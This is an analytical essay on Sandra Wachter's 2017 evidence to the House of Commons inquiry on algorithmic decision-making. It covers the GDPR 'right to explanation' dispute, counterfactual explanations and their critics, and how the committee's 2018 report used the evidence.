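# Sandra Wachter's evidence to the Commons inquiry on algorithms in decision-making

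## The inquiry and the argument that the GDPR gives no right to explanation (2016 to spring 2017)

In November 2017 Sandra Wachter, a lawyer at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford, gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. The committee was investigating decisions that organisations leave wholly or partly to software, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, an insurance policy or parole. Many people believed that the EU's new data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), would entitle anyone subject to such a decision to learn the reasons for it. Wachter and two colleagues had argued that it would not. The Institute had made a similar point to the committee months earlier, in a written submission under its own name (ALG0031). Both the submission and Wachter's oral evidence appear in the committee's final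 report, *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018).

### How the inquiry began

The committee had asked the public what to investigate, and Stephanie Mathisen of Sense about Science, a charity that campaigns for the use of evidence in public life, proposed algorithms. She wanted MPs to ask whether algorithms make bias worse or better, and how people could understand and challenge algorithmic decisions. Boing Boing's *UK Parliament to hold inquiry into algorithmic transparency* (2017) counted her pitch among three winners and reprinted part of it. She wrote that early drafts of the GDPR had included a "right to explanation", and that this "should be guaranteed". She also thought people might need an ombudsman or a regulator to turn to.

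*The Debate about Algorithms*, an Institute of Mathematics and its Applications article by someone who had coordinated evidence for the inquiry, dates its launch to 28 February 2017. The inquiry ended when the Commons voted on 19 April for an early general election. The new House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reopened it in September and kept the old submissions. It counted 78 in all, 31 of them new. Submissions from before the election carry the letters ALG and later ones ADM, so ALG0031 belongs to the first inquiry. Wachter appeared before the committee in the second, and introduced herself as a lawyer and researcher in data ethics, with a post at the Oxford Internet Institute and a fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science in London.

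### The provisions in dispute

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016. It would replace a 1995 directive on 25 May 2018. Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the "data controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Like other EU laws, the GDPR consists of binding articles preceded by numbered paragraphs called recitals. The recitals give the reasons for the law and help judges interpret it, but they are not binding.

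Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the controller to provide safeguards, including at least the right to have a human step in, to put one's point of view and to contest the decision. Recital 71 lists nearly the same safeguards but adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". No other part of the GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation.

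In 2016 the researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman published *EU Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right for users to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. The claim spread quickly through the technology press and into official documents. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi set out to refute it in 2017 in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*. They listed the public bodies that had repeated it, including the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Commons Science and Technology Committee, which had done so in a 2016 report on robotics and artificial intelligence.

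### The case against the right

Wachter's co-authors, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also worked at the Oxford and Turing institutes. The three began by distinguishing two meanings of "explanation". A controller can explain how a system works in general, including the kinds of data it uses, its logic and the purpose of its results. It can also explain a particular decision, including which facts about the person were used, how much each one weighed and why they led to that result. Timing also matters, because a controller can give the reasons for a decision only after it has been made.

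Wachter and colleagues use credit scoring as an example. Before a woman applies for a loan, the lender can tell her what types of data the scoring system uses, and that a low score may mean a higher interest rate. Once the system has scored her, the lender can also tell her her score, which of her data produced it and how those data were weighted. The public debate was about this second kind of explanation, which covers a single decision after it has been made. Wachter and colleagues looked for a right to it in three parts of the GDPR.

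Wachter and colleagues started with Article 22(3), whose list of safeguards does not include a right to explanation. Recital 71 cannot create that right, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital may "cast light on the interpretation" of a legal rule but cannot itself be one. Regulators can fine controllers for breaching their duties, and Wachter and colleagues also argued that it would be unfair and contrary to the rule of law to fine an organisation over a duty that the text never clearly imposed.

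The drafting history supports the same conclusion. The European Commission's original proposal of 2012 contained no right to explanation. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed adding one to the binding text of what is now Article 22, which would have entitled people to "human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The member states' governments, in the Council's draft of 2014, left the explanation out of the article and put it in a recital. The three institutions kept the Council's arrangement in their final negotiations. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the omission was deliberate, and it is hard to read the sequence otherwise. Mathisen had correctly said that a draft contained the right, but the negotiators had already declined to guarantee it.

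This history shows that Article 22(3) does not list an explanation among its minimum safeguards. The article might still require one, because the list opens with the words "at least" and the general duty is to take "suitable measures". Wachter and colleagues themselves said that a court could one day decide that a measure is not suitable without an explanation. The history is also little evidence about the other parts of the GDPR, since the dispute over the word "explanation" concerned this article.

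Articles 13 and 14 were the next possible source of a right to explanation. They require controllers to notify people about the use of their data, and for automated decision-making covered by Article 22, the notice must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the "envisaged consequences" for the person. Goodman and Flaxman had relied on this wording. The objection is that there is normally no decision to explain when the notice is due, so it can only describe the system. Controllers must give the notice when they collect the data or, if the data come from a third party, within about a month. The two articles also refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22 but not to paragraph 3, which contains the safeguards.

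That left Article 15, the right of access, and here the case is much less tidy. Article 15 uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, "meaningful information about the logic involved" included, but the person can invoke it at any time. Someone can ask after a rejection. The objection about time falls away, and Wachter and colleagues conceded that wording alone could not settle the matter. They still thought that Article 15 covered only the system, and gave several reasons:

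- "Envisaged consequences" looks forward, and makes little sense as a description of a decision already taken. The German version speaks of intended effects, which suggests the purpose of a system more than the story of one case.
- Where the drafters meant the reasons for a decision, in recital 71, they wrote "an explanation of the decision reached". It would be odd to use quite different words in Article 15 for the same thing.
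- The 1995 directive had already given people access to the "logic involved", and national law had mostly kept this to the general working of the system. In France and the UK, controllers had to name the factors they took into account but not the exact weight of each.
- German law had an access right to the "logical structure" of the processing and, separately, a right to the main reasons for an unfavourable decision. If access to the logic already included the reasons, the second right would have been superfluous.

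The argument relies mainly on national precedents, which support it less than they appear to. In the leading German judgment, from 2014, the Federal Court of Justice protected the scoring formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring agency, as a trade secret, along with the weights and the comparison groups. But the judges also held that there had been no automated decision, because the software had only helped a human prepare to make one. They therefore declined to rule on how much of the "logic involved" a person may see. In Austria, most decisions required an explanation of the system only, but one decision of the data protection commission counted the criteria and their weights as part of the logic, subject to trade secrets. Hardly any court had tested the question in more than twenty years of the directive, so Wachter and colleagues were extrapolating from a small and somewhat contradictory record.

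In their view, the GDPR instead contained a "right to be informed", which let a person learn that a controller used automated decision-making and roughly how the system worked.

### Limits that would apply to any such right

Wachter and colleagues thought that even if the right did exist, it would change little, because most of the restrictions in Article 22 would apply to it too.

The most serious is the word "solely", which leaves unclear whether a human has made the decision when a bank employee glances at the computer's recommendation and signs it. Mario Martini, a German commentator on the GDPR, held that Article 22 does not cover software that merely assists or prepares a decision. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave had argued, about the 1995 directive, that a decision is still automated if nobody actively assesses the result before making it official. Parliament had wanted the article to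 cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the negotiators dropped "or predominantly", which favours Martini's narrower reading. On that reading, a controller could escape both the safeguards and the duty to disclose the logic by adding token human involvement.

The GDPR has other gaps. The safeguards of Article 22(3) do not apply to decisions authorised by national or EU law. That law must lay down its own "suitable measures", which the GDPR does not specify. A controller may take an automated decision that is necessary for a contract without asking the person first, and the GDPR does not define "necessary". Trade secrets can limit what a person gets to see, although under recital 63 they should not lead to a refusal of all information.

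It was unclear even whether Article 22 barred controllers from taking the automated decisions it covered unless an exception applied, or only let people object to them. Under the second reading, people would first have to find out that a decision was automated and then make the effort to object. The 1995 directive had the same ambiguity, which countries resolved differently. Germany, Austria and several others wrote a prohibition into national law, while the UK left it to individuals to make a request.

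The paper's title is bolder than its contents. Wachter and colleagues described four ways in which a right to explanation might still arise. Member states could legislate for one, or controllers could offer one voluntarily. Courts could also read one into the safeguards of Article 22(3) or the right of access in Article 15. They called the two judicial routes the most plausible, though a few paragraphs later they described the Article 15 route as "plausible (but unlikely)", a prediction that courts would later test.

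### The replies

The main counter-arguments appeared later in 2017, and two of them start from the word "meaningful". In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued that Articles 13 to 15 do create a right to explanation. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person whose data are used, who is usually not an engineer. They proposed that it should at least enable that person to exercise their rights under the GDPR and human rights law. They also disputed the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision, arguing that anyone who fully knows how a system works and what went into it can work out why it produced a particular result.

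The attack on the distinction only half succeeds. If a lender adds up points for income, years at the same address and missed payments, and publishes the points, a rejected applicant can calculate her own score and see why it was too low. The two kinds of explanation then become the same. Wachter and colleagues had allowed for this when a simple model is fully disclosed. But the lender in the older national cases could name the three factors without disclosing the points. The applicant would then know which factors were considered but not which had counted against her. With a machine-learning model that combines thousands of variables, even full disclosure would not help most people understand the decision.

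The argument about purpose is harder to answer. A person who has no idea what produced a decision will struggle to contest it. Wachter and colleagues made a similar point when discussing how courts might one day widen Article 22(3), observing that one could call the right to contest "meaningless if the data subject cannot understand how" the decision came about. Both sides therefore accepted that the argument could be made, but disagreed about whether it already described the law. Wachter's best remaining textual point is that identical words in Articles 13 and 15 ought to mean the same thing, and in Article 13 they cannot mean the reasons for a decision. This seems to weaken Selbst and Powles's case without defeating it, since the same duty may well require a fuller account once a decision has been made.

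Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé replied in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*. They used "legibility" to mean that people should be able to understand both the data and how an algorithm handles them, which takes more than disclosure. They read Articles 13 to 15, Article 22 and recital 71 as parts of one scheme, in which token human involvement would not exempt a decision from the law and trade secrets would carry less weight than under the directive.

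Their use of the recital is more defensible than it may sound. According to the authorities that Wachter and her colleagues themselves cited, a recital cannot create a duty but can resolve an ambiguity in an article. Wachter and her colleagues insisted that the list of minimum safeguards in Article 22(3) is not ambiguous, and they were right. It is hard to say the same of "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Article 15, a phrase on which European lawyers had failed to agree for two decades. If recital 71 can be used to interpret that phrase, Article 15 may provide a right to explanation. However, a court that took the drafting history seriously might hesitate to read into Article 15 what the negotiators had kept out of Article 22.

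As the debate stood in 2017, the narrow claim was sound, because Article 22 does not list a right to explanation and the recital that mentions one is not legally binding. The broad claim that no such right exists anywhere in the GDPR was one defensible reading of Article 15 among others.

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned that a right to explanation could become a distraction, even if lawyers managed to establish it. Most people lack the time and knowledge to request an explanation, understand it and act on it. The explanations computer scientists can extract from complex models are often not the ones a person with a grievance needs. Some harms also fall on groups, and nobody can detect them from a single case. Edwards and Veale instead looked to tools that are applied before a system does damage or that don't depend on individual complaints, such as impact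 assessments and certification, alongside other GDPR rights such as erasure.

Much of this is persuasive, and it applies to every right that individuals have to enforce themselves, including the right to contest. It is less persuasive as a reason to do without explanations. Even if an audit shows that a lender's model is fair on average, an applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payments still needs to know that they were refused because of missed payments.

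### What the Institute told the committee

ALG0031 reached the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in the spring of 2017, before most of these replies. Parliament published it under the Institute's name, and the committee's printed list of evidence gives no individual authors. Its legal point is plainly the one Wachter and her colleagues were making, but that does not establish who wrote it. This account relies on the passages the committee quoted or cited, not on the full text.

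The Institute began with the spread of automated decisions into "sensitive areas of life, such as health insurance, credit scoring or recruiting", and argued that people should be better able to understand how algorithms shape their lives. In the Science and Technology Committee's paraphrase, it pointed out that Article 22 omits the right to explanation, which appears only in a recital that serves as guidance. The committee's citation thus covers the strongest part of the academic argument and does not mention Article 15, where the argument was weakest.

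The Institute also made proposals, including audits, that partly address the worry Edwards and Veale would raise. An audit could leave a "procedural record" that helps controllers to detect when decisions "harm individuals and groups", explain how this happened and see under what conditions it might happen again. The mention of groups matters because someone who examines thousands of decisions together can tell whether the system turns down some kinds of people more often than others, which a rejected applicant cannot learn from even a perfect explanation of her own case.

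The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee also quoted at some length the other proposal, for an "AI Watchdog". This "trusted and independent regulatory body" would ideally have expertise ranging from law and ethics to computer science. It would have its own resources and the authority to carry out inspections, to ensure that algorithmic decisions were "fair, unbiased and transparent". ITPro's *Calls for watchdog to prevent AI discrimination* had already reported that a team from the University of Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute wanted a "trusted third party" to investigate automated systems, partly because companies guard the technical details closely.

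The power to inspect is the important part of the design. In the European cases, trade secrecy had been the usual reason for refusing people the weights behind their scores. An inspector can examine the weights without publishing them, and without waiting for a complaint or for the courts to decide what "meaningful information" means. Such a body would need a statute, a budget and staff who could read a machine-learning model. In the spring of 2017 the UK had no regulator set up for that purpose. The closest was the ICO, whose remit was personal data rather than algorithms as such.

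## What Wachter told the MPs in November 2017

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee took evidence from Wachter on 14 November 2017. She appeared with Silkie Carlo of the human rights group Liberty and Pavel Klimov, a solicitor who chaired the Law Society's technology and law group. The panel answered questions 45 to 88 in the transcript.

Wachter's answers are separate evidence from the Institute's written submission (ALG0031), but Stephanie Peacock MP asked her to elaborate on its statement that algorithmic decisions can harm people in new ways (Q55). Wachter replied that machine-learning systems are unpredictable, so an organisation may discriminate against people without knowing it. The systems can also draw sensitive conclusions from data that look neutral, such as a postcode.

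### Gaps in the law

Wachter welcomed the GDPR's right to contest an automated decision but doubted that people could make much use of it (Q56). Someone who thinks a refusal was wrong or discriminatory has to say why, and so needs to know the reasons for it. The GDPR did not clearly oblige anyone to give them, since the right to an explanation appeared only in recital 71. UKAuthority's *Statistics chief tells MPs that public bodies show a ‘lack of confidence’*, a trade press report of the hearing, highlighted this argument.

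In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, released about a week earlier, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) pointed out that the GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data but does not make the controller say which data influenced a decision. A person looking for the mistake might have to check tens of thousands of items. They also argued that an explanation is not a legal precondition for contesting a decision, so Wachter's point to the MPs was about whether the right to contest would work in practice.

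Trade secrets were another obstacle. Klimov knew of no published case in which anyone had effectively used the existing right to learn the logic behind an automated decision. Wachter pointed to the few Austrian and German disputes over credit scores, in which trade secrets had limited what people learned (Q56). She added that companies can keep a system secret even when they can technically explain it, so better methods of explanation would not be enough.

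Darren Jones MP asked whether a company that pseudonymises data, by replacing names with codes, could then target individuals without their having any data protection rights (Q61). Wachter said yes, and thought the problem went further, because the law covers only personal data. An employer can train an algorithm on anonymised records, or on the histories of past employees, and use the resulting profile to judge an applicant who has no rights over that data. She suggested a new definition of personal data.

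Wachter's answer went too far. Recital 26 of the GDPR treats coded data as personal data if someone can still link them to a person. The applicant's own details are also personal data when the employer feeds them into the system, so a solely automated rejection would still fall under Article 22. But Wachter had identified a real gap, because the applicant cannot inspect or dispute the records from which the system learned to mark her down.

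Bill Grant MP asked whether humans should stay involved in these decisions. In sensitive areas such as criminal justice, Wachter preferred a judge assisted by software to software alone (Q76). But a decision involving a human is no longer "solely" automated, so the law's safeguards did not apply to the arrangement she considered safer. She proposed extending them to decisions that are "either solely or predominantly automated", much as the European Parliament had tried to do.

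It would be hard to tell when a computer contributes more to a decision than a person does. Durham police used a tool called Hart to estimate whether suspects would reoffend, and left the final decision to an officer. The committee's chair, Norman Lamb, asked whether anyone had checked if officers ever went against the tool's advice (Q85). Carlo had asked Durham for the figures but had not received them, and Wachter knew of none. She wondered whether an officer would be punished for overruling the tool.

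Wachter also raised the GDPR's failure to specify safeguards for automated decisions that national law authorises. The standard could be higher or lower than explicit consent (Q52). The UK was settling this in the Data Protection Bill, then before Parliament. Carlo objected that the Bill exempted the police and intelligence services too broadly. Wachter agreed, and welcomed amendments proposed in the House of Lords that would inform people of such decisions and let them ask for reconsideration or for a new decision that was not solely automated. MPs could close this gap more easily than the others she described, because the GDPR had left it to national parliaments.

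The last gap Wachter identified was the lack of coding standards. Martin Whitfield MP had asked about strict liability, which would let an injured person claim compensation without proving that anyone was at fault (Q82). Klimov feared that it would penalise innocent users of a faulty tool. Wachter said that standards had to come first, because someone who sues for negligence must show that the developer fell short of a standard, and none existed (Q84). This is a good argument for writing standards but a weaker reason to postpone strict liability, since it would not require claimants to prove negligence.

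### Consent, disclosure and Wachter's remedies

Wachter considered an old uncertainty about Article 22 settled, because the ICO and the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's data protection regulators, now read it as a prohibition with exceptions rather than merely a right to object (Q65). UKAuthority still described it as a right to opt out.

Klimov thought a prohibition was probably right but disliked that it made businesses collect consent in advance. People already clicked through layers of notices and agreed to "anything and everything under the sun" (Q54). He wanted the law to set out which uses of data are fair, regardless of whether the person has consented or the data count as personal. Wachter had more faith in better notices, and suggested simple icons to show what a website does with people's data (Q57). Klimov replied that icons only give people more to click through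 (Q66). She answered that organisations can often act without consent, and that people who cannot object should at least know what is happening (Q67). That is a fair defence of notices, but it doesn't show that consent protects people, and Klimov had the better argument on that point.

They also differed over disclosure. Klimov opposed a general duty to publish source code, which he thought would burden start-ups and help bad actors while telling most people very little (Q70). He preferred a logical explanation based on a system's inputs and outputs. He said that people drink Coca-Cola without knowing the formula, and that the law might force companies to open up only particularly intrusive systems, in a controlled setting, after something had gone wrong (Q72).

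Wachter wanted checks that could take place before a system failed, though she did not ask for publication either. She suggested that a trusted third party could examine a system without revealing its secrets. For example, someone who suspected discrimination could complain to the ICO, which could then investigate the code. Algorithms for highly sensitive areas could also be tested and certified before use (Q73).

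At the end of the session Lamb asked whether the government needed a new body to recommend a framework. Wachter said that "an advisory body is exactly what is needed", with proper resources, expertise and authority (Q88). She said it should include the social sciences and humanities, and give a voice to charities and consumer groups. The Institute had asked in ALG0031 for a regulator that could carry out inspections, but Wachter did not say whether the advisory body's "authority" should include a power to inspect.

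### Counterfactual explanations

Jones asked whether companies with complicated systems and many suppliers could explain at all what was happening in those systems (Q60). Wachter replied that the full reasons might be beyond human understanding, but that a rejected applicant may need something simpler. Suppose a lender tells a man that it refused him a loan because his income was £30,000, and that it would have accepted him at £45,000. He learns that income mattered, can object if he actually earns more, and knows roughly when to reapply, all without seeing how the system works.

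A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a decision to come out otherwise. There are usually several for the same decision. For example, a lender might accept anyone whose income plus half of their savings is at least £45,000. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has no savings would have been accepted if they earned £45,000, if they had £30,000 in savings, or if they earned £40,000 and had £10,000 in savings. All three explanations are true, but giving only the first leaves out the role of savings.

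Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by leaving the trained model as it is and searching for an altered version of the person. Write x for the person's actual data, x′ for the altered data, f(x′) for the model's result on them and y′ for the desired result. The search minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the altered data miss the desired result. The second, d, measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms, and the program raises λ until the result is close enough to the target. The program starts from several random points because a search can get stuck on a poor answer. The different answers it finds can serve as alternatives.

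The distance has to put pounds, years and exam marks on one scale. For each variable k, the method divides the size of the change by the median absolute deviation (MAD), and then adds up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of income is the median of the distances between people's incomes and the median income. A change therefore counts for less if people in the data vary widely on that variable. Adding up absolute differences also favours answers that change only one or two things, which makes them easier to understand.

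This scaling can change what the lender tells an applicant, even when the lending rule stays the same. Suppose the MAD in one lender's data is £10,000 for income and £5,000 for savings. Earning £15,000 more then has a distance of 1.5, saving £30,000 has a distance of 6, and the mixture has a distance of 3, so the lender would tell the applicant to earn more. If the MAD is instead £5,000 for income and £20,000 for savings, the distances are 3, 1.5 and 2.5, and the lender would tell the same applicant to save.

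Wachter and colleagues tried the method on data about law students. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and the score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They then asked what would have given each student an average prediction, set at 0. With a cruder distance that ignored the different scales, the program suggested a race of 0.3 and, once they had restricted race to its two recorded values, an earlier grade average of −1.6. With the MAD scaling and the same restriction on race, the answers became readable:

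| Student | Predicted score | Actual LSAT | Recorded race | Change needed for a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 39.0 | white | LSAT of 34.0 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 48.0 | white | LSAT of 32.4 |
| 3 | −0.77 | 28.0 | black | LSAT of 33.5 and white |
| 4 | −0.83 | 28.5 | black | LSAT of 35.8 and white |
| 5 | −0.57 | 18.3 | white | LSAT of 34.9 |

The third and fourth rows show that the model took race into account. The other three rows came from the same model but do not mention race. Wachter and her co-authors rightly concluded that a counterfactual can reveal that a decision depended on race, but that the absence of race from a counterfactual does not prove the decision was independent of it. They thought large-scale statistical analysis was a better way to find systematic bias.

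Their second test used medical data on women of Pima (Native American) heritage. A similar network estimated each woman's risk of diabetes from eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and the program searched for changes that would give a risk score of 0.5. One woman would have had that score if her insulin level had been 154.3 two hours into a test. Another would have needed particular levels of both glucose and insulin. Both tests show that a computer can produce short, true statements about a model, but neither measured whether anyone could understand or use those statements.

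In the paper, Wachter and colleagues proposed giving such explanations on request for every automated decision, favourable or not, even if a human had taken part. This would avoid the problem Wachter described at Q76 and reveal much less than disclosing the formulas and weights that courts had generally let companies keep secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in 2025 that such information could be appropriate.

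### Criticisms and later evidence

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argued that the method assumes too much, including that people can change one fact about themselves without changing others. For example, if a lender counts both income and length of employment, an applicant told only to earn more may change jobs, reach the stated income and be rejected again because she has just started. If she had waited for a raise in her old job, she might have qualified with less than the stated income, because her length of employment would also have grown.

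Wachter and colleagues had already recognised this problem and replied that a lender can calculate the effect of several changes together. But the lender would need to know which changes tend to go together, and the method was supposed to work without a model of cause and effect. Their better reply is that a counterfactual still shows which data mattered. An applicant checking her file for a mistake does not need to know how a career change affects income. The criticism therefore weakens counterfactuals much more as advice than as grounds for contesting a decision.

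The distance measure has a similar weakness, because variation in a lender's data is a poor guide to the effort a change takes. Barocas and colleagues noted that a year in a job might count the same as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, and that how hard a change is to make differs from person to person.

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this with 20 online workers, who chose between pairs of changes that would turn a loan refusal into an approval. The workers preferred the option that was closer by the usual kind of measure in only 63.81% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The test was hard because the researchers had picked pairs on which that measure disagreed with another one. After a larger study with 41 people, they built a model that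 allowed for which changes each person found difficult or ruled out, and it predicted choices with 84.37% accuracy. The loans in these studies were imaginary, and nobody had to make the changes. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) found that researchers had still rarely examined how such personal limits affect the results.

One answer is to offer several counterfactuals and let people choose, as Wachter and colleagues recommended. Barocas and colleagues warned that someone who collects enough counterfactuals could reconstruct the model, which would remove one of the method's attractions for companies. Wachter and colleagues anticipated this in their 2017 paper and assumed a reasonable limit on how many would be offered.

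Lenders also update their models, so an applicant may make the recommended change and find that the rule has changed. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a lender could agree by contract to honour a counterfactual for a set period. This would work for a yes-or-no decision, but Klimov had told the MPs that many systems decide what price to offer (Q60). Barocas and colleagues developed the same objection. A lender might tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning that a different change would have qualified her for a cheap one.

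Organisations that let language models explain their own decisions face a newer difficulty. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested models that made yes-or-no predictions and then proposed counterfactuals, which are changes to the input data meant to reverse those predictions. The changes usually worked but were far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most of the answers failed to reverse the prediction. A counterfactual is reliable only if someone checks it by running the altered data through the model.

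The most serious criticism is that the company using the model can choose which explanation to give. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender whose model uses income, gender and years worked. The lender truthfully tells a rejected woman that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but does not tell her that the model would also have accepted her if she were a man. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that a company can make its counterfactuals look fair to an auditor when they are not, and had identified partial remedies.

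Hinns and colleagues found that auditors can rarely detect this kind of selection, even with full access to the procedure that produces the explanations. Methods used honestly already give such varied explanations that a dishonest choice does not stand out. Hinns and colleagues recommend standard procedures that an outsider can repeat, which would leave the lender less freedom to choose. Barocas and colleagues had also wanted companies to disclose how they generate their explanations, and thought the law might oblige them to act in the applicant's interest.

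These findings strengthen the case for the audits Wachter recommended at Q73, if the auditor examines the decisions as well as the explanations. An auditor with access to the model can change the gender on thousands of applications and count how many decisions change.

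## How the committee's report of May 2018 used the evidence

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its report on 23 May 2018, two days before the GDPR began to apply. The committee had heard 21 witnesses over four days. It named Wachter in four of the report's 97 paragraphs and cited the Institute's written submission (ALG0031) in four others, all in the chapters on accountability and regulation. Many of its recommendations were for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body that the government was setting up.

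| Point | Evidence | Paragraph | What the committee recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability needs standards first | Wachter | 49 | The Centre should evaluate principles and codes (56) |
| Audits can show when and how decisions do harm | Institute | 52 | The Centre should evaluate audits (56) |
| Counterfactuals can explain a decision without opening the system | Wachter | 63 | Nothing specific |
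| People should understand how algorithms shape their lives | Institute | 64 | Published explanations by default where rights are affected (66) |
| Article 22 omits the right to explanation | Institute | 65 | The Centre and the ICO should consider further safeguards (67) |
| The meaning of a "significant" effect is unclear | Wachter | 74 | A general review of the GDPR by May 2019 (91) |
| Few people read terms and conditions | Wachter | 80 | The government, the ICO and the Centre should monitor the rules (91) |
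| The UK needs an AI watchdog | Institute | 96 | A review of existing regulators instead (97) |

### The right to explanation

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reported the Institute's point about Article 22 in paragraph 65, citing only ALG0031. It adopted the point in paragraph 67, noting that the government had "not gone beyond the GDPR's non-binding provisions". This corrected the previous committee, which in 2016 had repeated the claim that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. But the 2018 committee did not discuss the right of access in Article 15, and so treated a question that still divided lawyers as settled.

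The committee also looked for a right to explanation in the Data Protection Bill. The Bill let people ask for "the reasoning underlying" a decision only when the intelligence services had processed their data, and it gave no equivalent right to someone turned down by a bank.

In paragraph 67, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called the right to explanation "a key part of achieving accountability", but it did not ask the government to legislate for it. It was too late to change the Bill, which became law on the day the report came out. The committee observed that people could not formally challenge every algorithmic decision or seek redress for its effects. It asked the Centre and the ICO to consider the scope for "such safeguards" in a review of the GDPR, due by May 2019. The committee probably meant this phrase to include the right to explanation, since paragraph 67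 opens with that right. However, the phrase directly follows the mention of challenge and redress, and in the report's summary the committee asked the two bodies to examine only those.

In paragraph 66, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wanted the government's "default position" to be that explanations of how algorithms work should be published when the algorithms affect "the rights and liberties of individuals". If private developers of public-service algorithms had secrets to protect, the government could explore "data trusts", which set agreed rules for sharing sensitive data. The committee also wanted the Centre to examine how to make explanations good enough for "a reasonable person" to challenge a decision. *How should the Government ensure responsible use of algorithms?*, the committee's short online guide to the report, repeats this recommendation.

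In the terms of Wachter's 2017 paper, this is an explanation of a system rather than of a decision. The committee expected that publishing explanations of systems would make it easier to explain decisions, and sometimes it would. But suppose a council announces that its housing algorithm considers income, household size and time on the waiting list. A mother whom the algorithm ranks low still does not know that the council has recorded two children instead of three. She cannot challenge the mistake until someone tells her what the council recorded about her, which a general description of the algorithm will not do.

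It is also unclear whom paragraph 66 covers. A "default position" for the government sounds like a policy for public services, and would not obviously apply to a private lender, Wachter's usual example. The summary says more broadly that algorithms should be "transparent" by default when they "affect the public", which could cover many more systems and require more disclosure. However, governments reply to a committee's numbered recommendations, so the narrower wording matters more.

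Some press coverage made the recommendation sound stronger. Trendall (2018), in *Government must help citizens challenge algorithm decisions, MPs conclude*, reported that MPs had urged the government to consider a "legally enforceable" right to explanation. Neither paragraph uses those words, and paragraph 67 gives the task to the Centre and the ICO. The reading is understandable, because the committee had just complained that the existing provisions were not binding. Trendall quoted most of paragraph 67 later in the article, so readers could see there what the MPs had asked for.

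UKAuthority had caused a different confusion after the November hearing by reporting agreement among witnesses "that citizens have what Wachter described as 'a right to explanation'". It may have meant that citizens should have this right, but if read as a statement of the law, the claim is the opposite of what Wachter had told the MPs.

### The loan example

In paragraph 63 the committee listed ways to make a right to explanation work, including dashboards that display a few key measures of an algorithm. It began with counterfactual explanations, for which it said Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society "saw scope". It then quoted Wachter's example of a rejected loan applicant, who might learn that "if your income were £15,000 higher you would have been accepted", and cited her answer at Q60.

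Those words do not appear in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017), the published transcript of the hearing. At Q60 Wachter gave both incomes, £30,000 and £45,000. Nor do the words come from Shah, whose example at Q15 was a woman who would have got a job if she had been a man, and who credited the approach to a member of the next panel. Someone drafting the report most likely replaced Wachter's two figures with the difference between them and kept the quotation marks.

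The arithmetic is right, but the change makes the example less useful. If the applicant earns £40,000 but the lender has mistakenly recorded £30,000, Wachter's version shows her the error at once. If the lender says only that she needed £15,000 more, as in the committee's version, she will conclude that the threshold is £55,000 and may never find out that her file is wrong. The committee kept Wachter's remark that a counterfactual gives people "some grounds to contest" a decision, but its version of the example gives them much weaker grounds.

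The committee did not recommend counterfactuals or any other kind of explanation for individuals. This is a pity, because a counterfactual that stated the facts the council had used could have explained the decision to the mother in the housing example, which a published description could not do.

### Article 22 and human involvement

Wachter had told the MPs that regulators now read Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. The committee instead wrote that the article applies when the person "objects" (paragraph 73) and that it provides "an opt-out" (paragraph 90). Two other passages in the report fit a prohibition much better than an opt-out. Paragraph 73 also quotes the ICO's view that organisations would need explicit consent unless a decision was trivial, necessary for a contract or authorised by law. In paragraph 78 the committee concluded that, if no human was involved, the GDPR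 would effectively prohibit the kind of algorithm that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had reportedly used to target voters.

The mistake affected the committee's conclusions. In paragraph 90, the committee worried that people could not opt out of an automated decision if they did not know about it. This is less of a concern under a prohibition, because an organisation with no exception to rely on breaks the law whether or not anyone objects. However, people who are unaware of a lawful automated decision still will not contest it.

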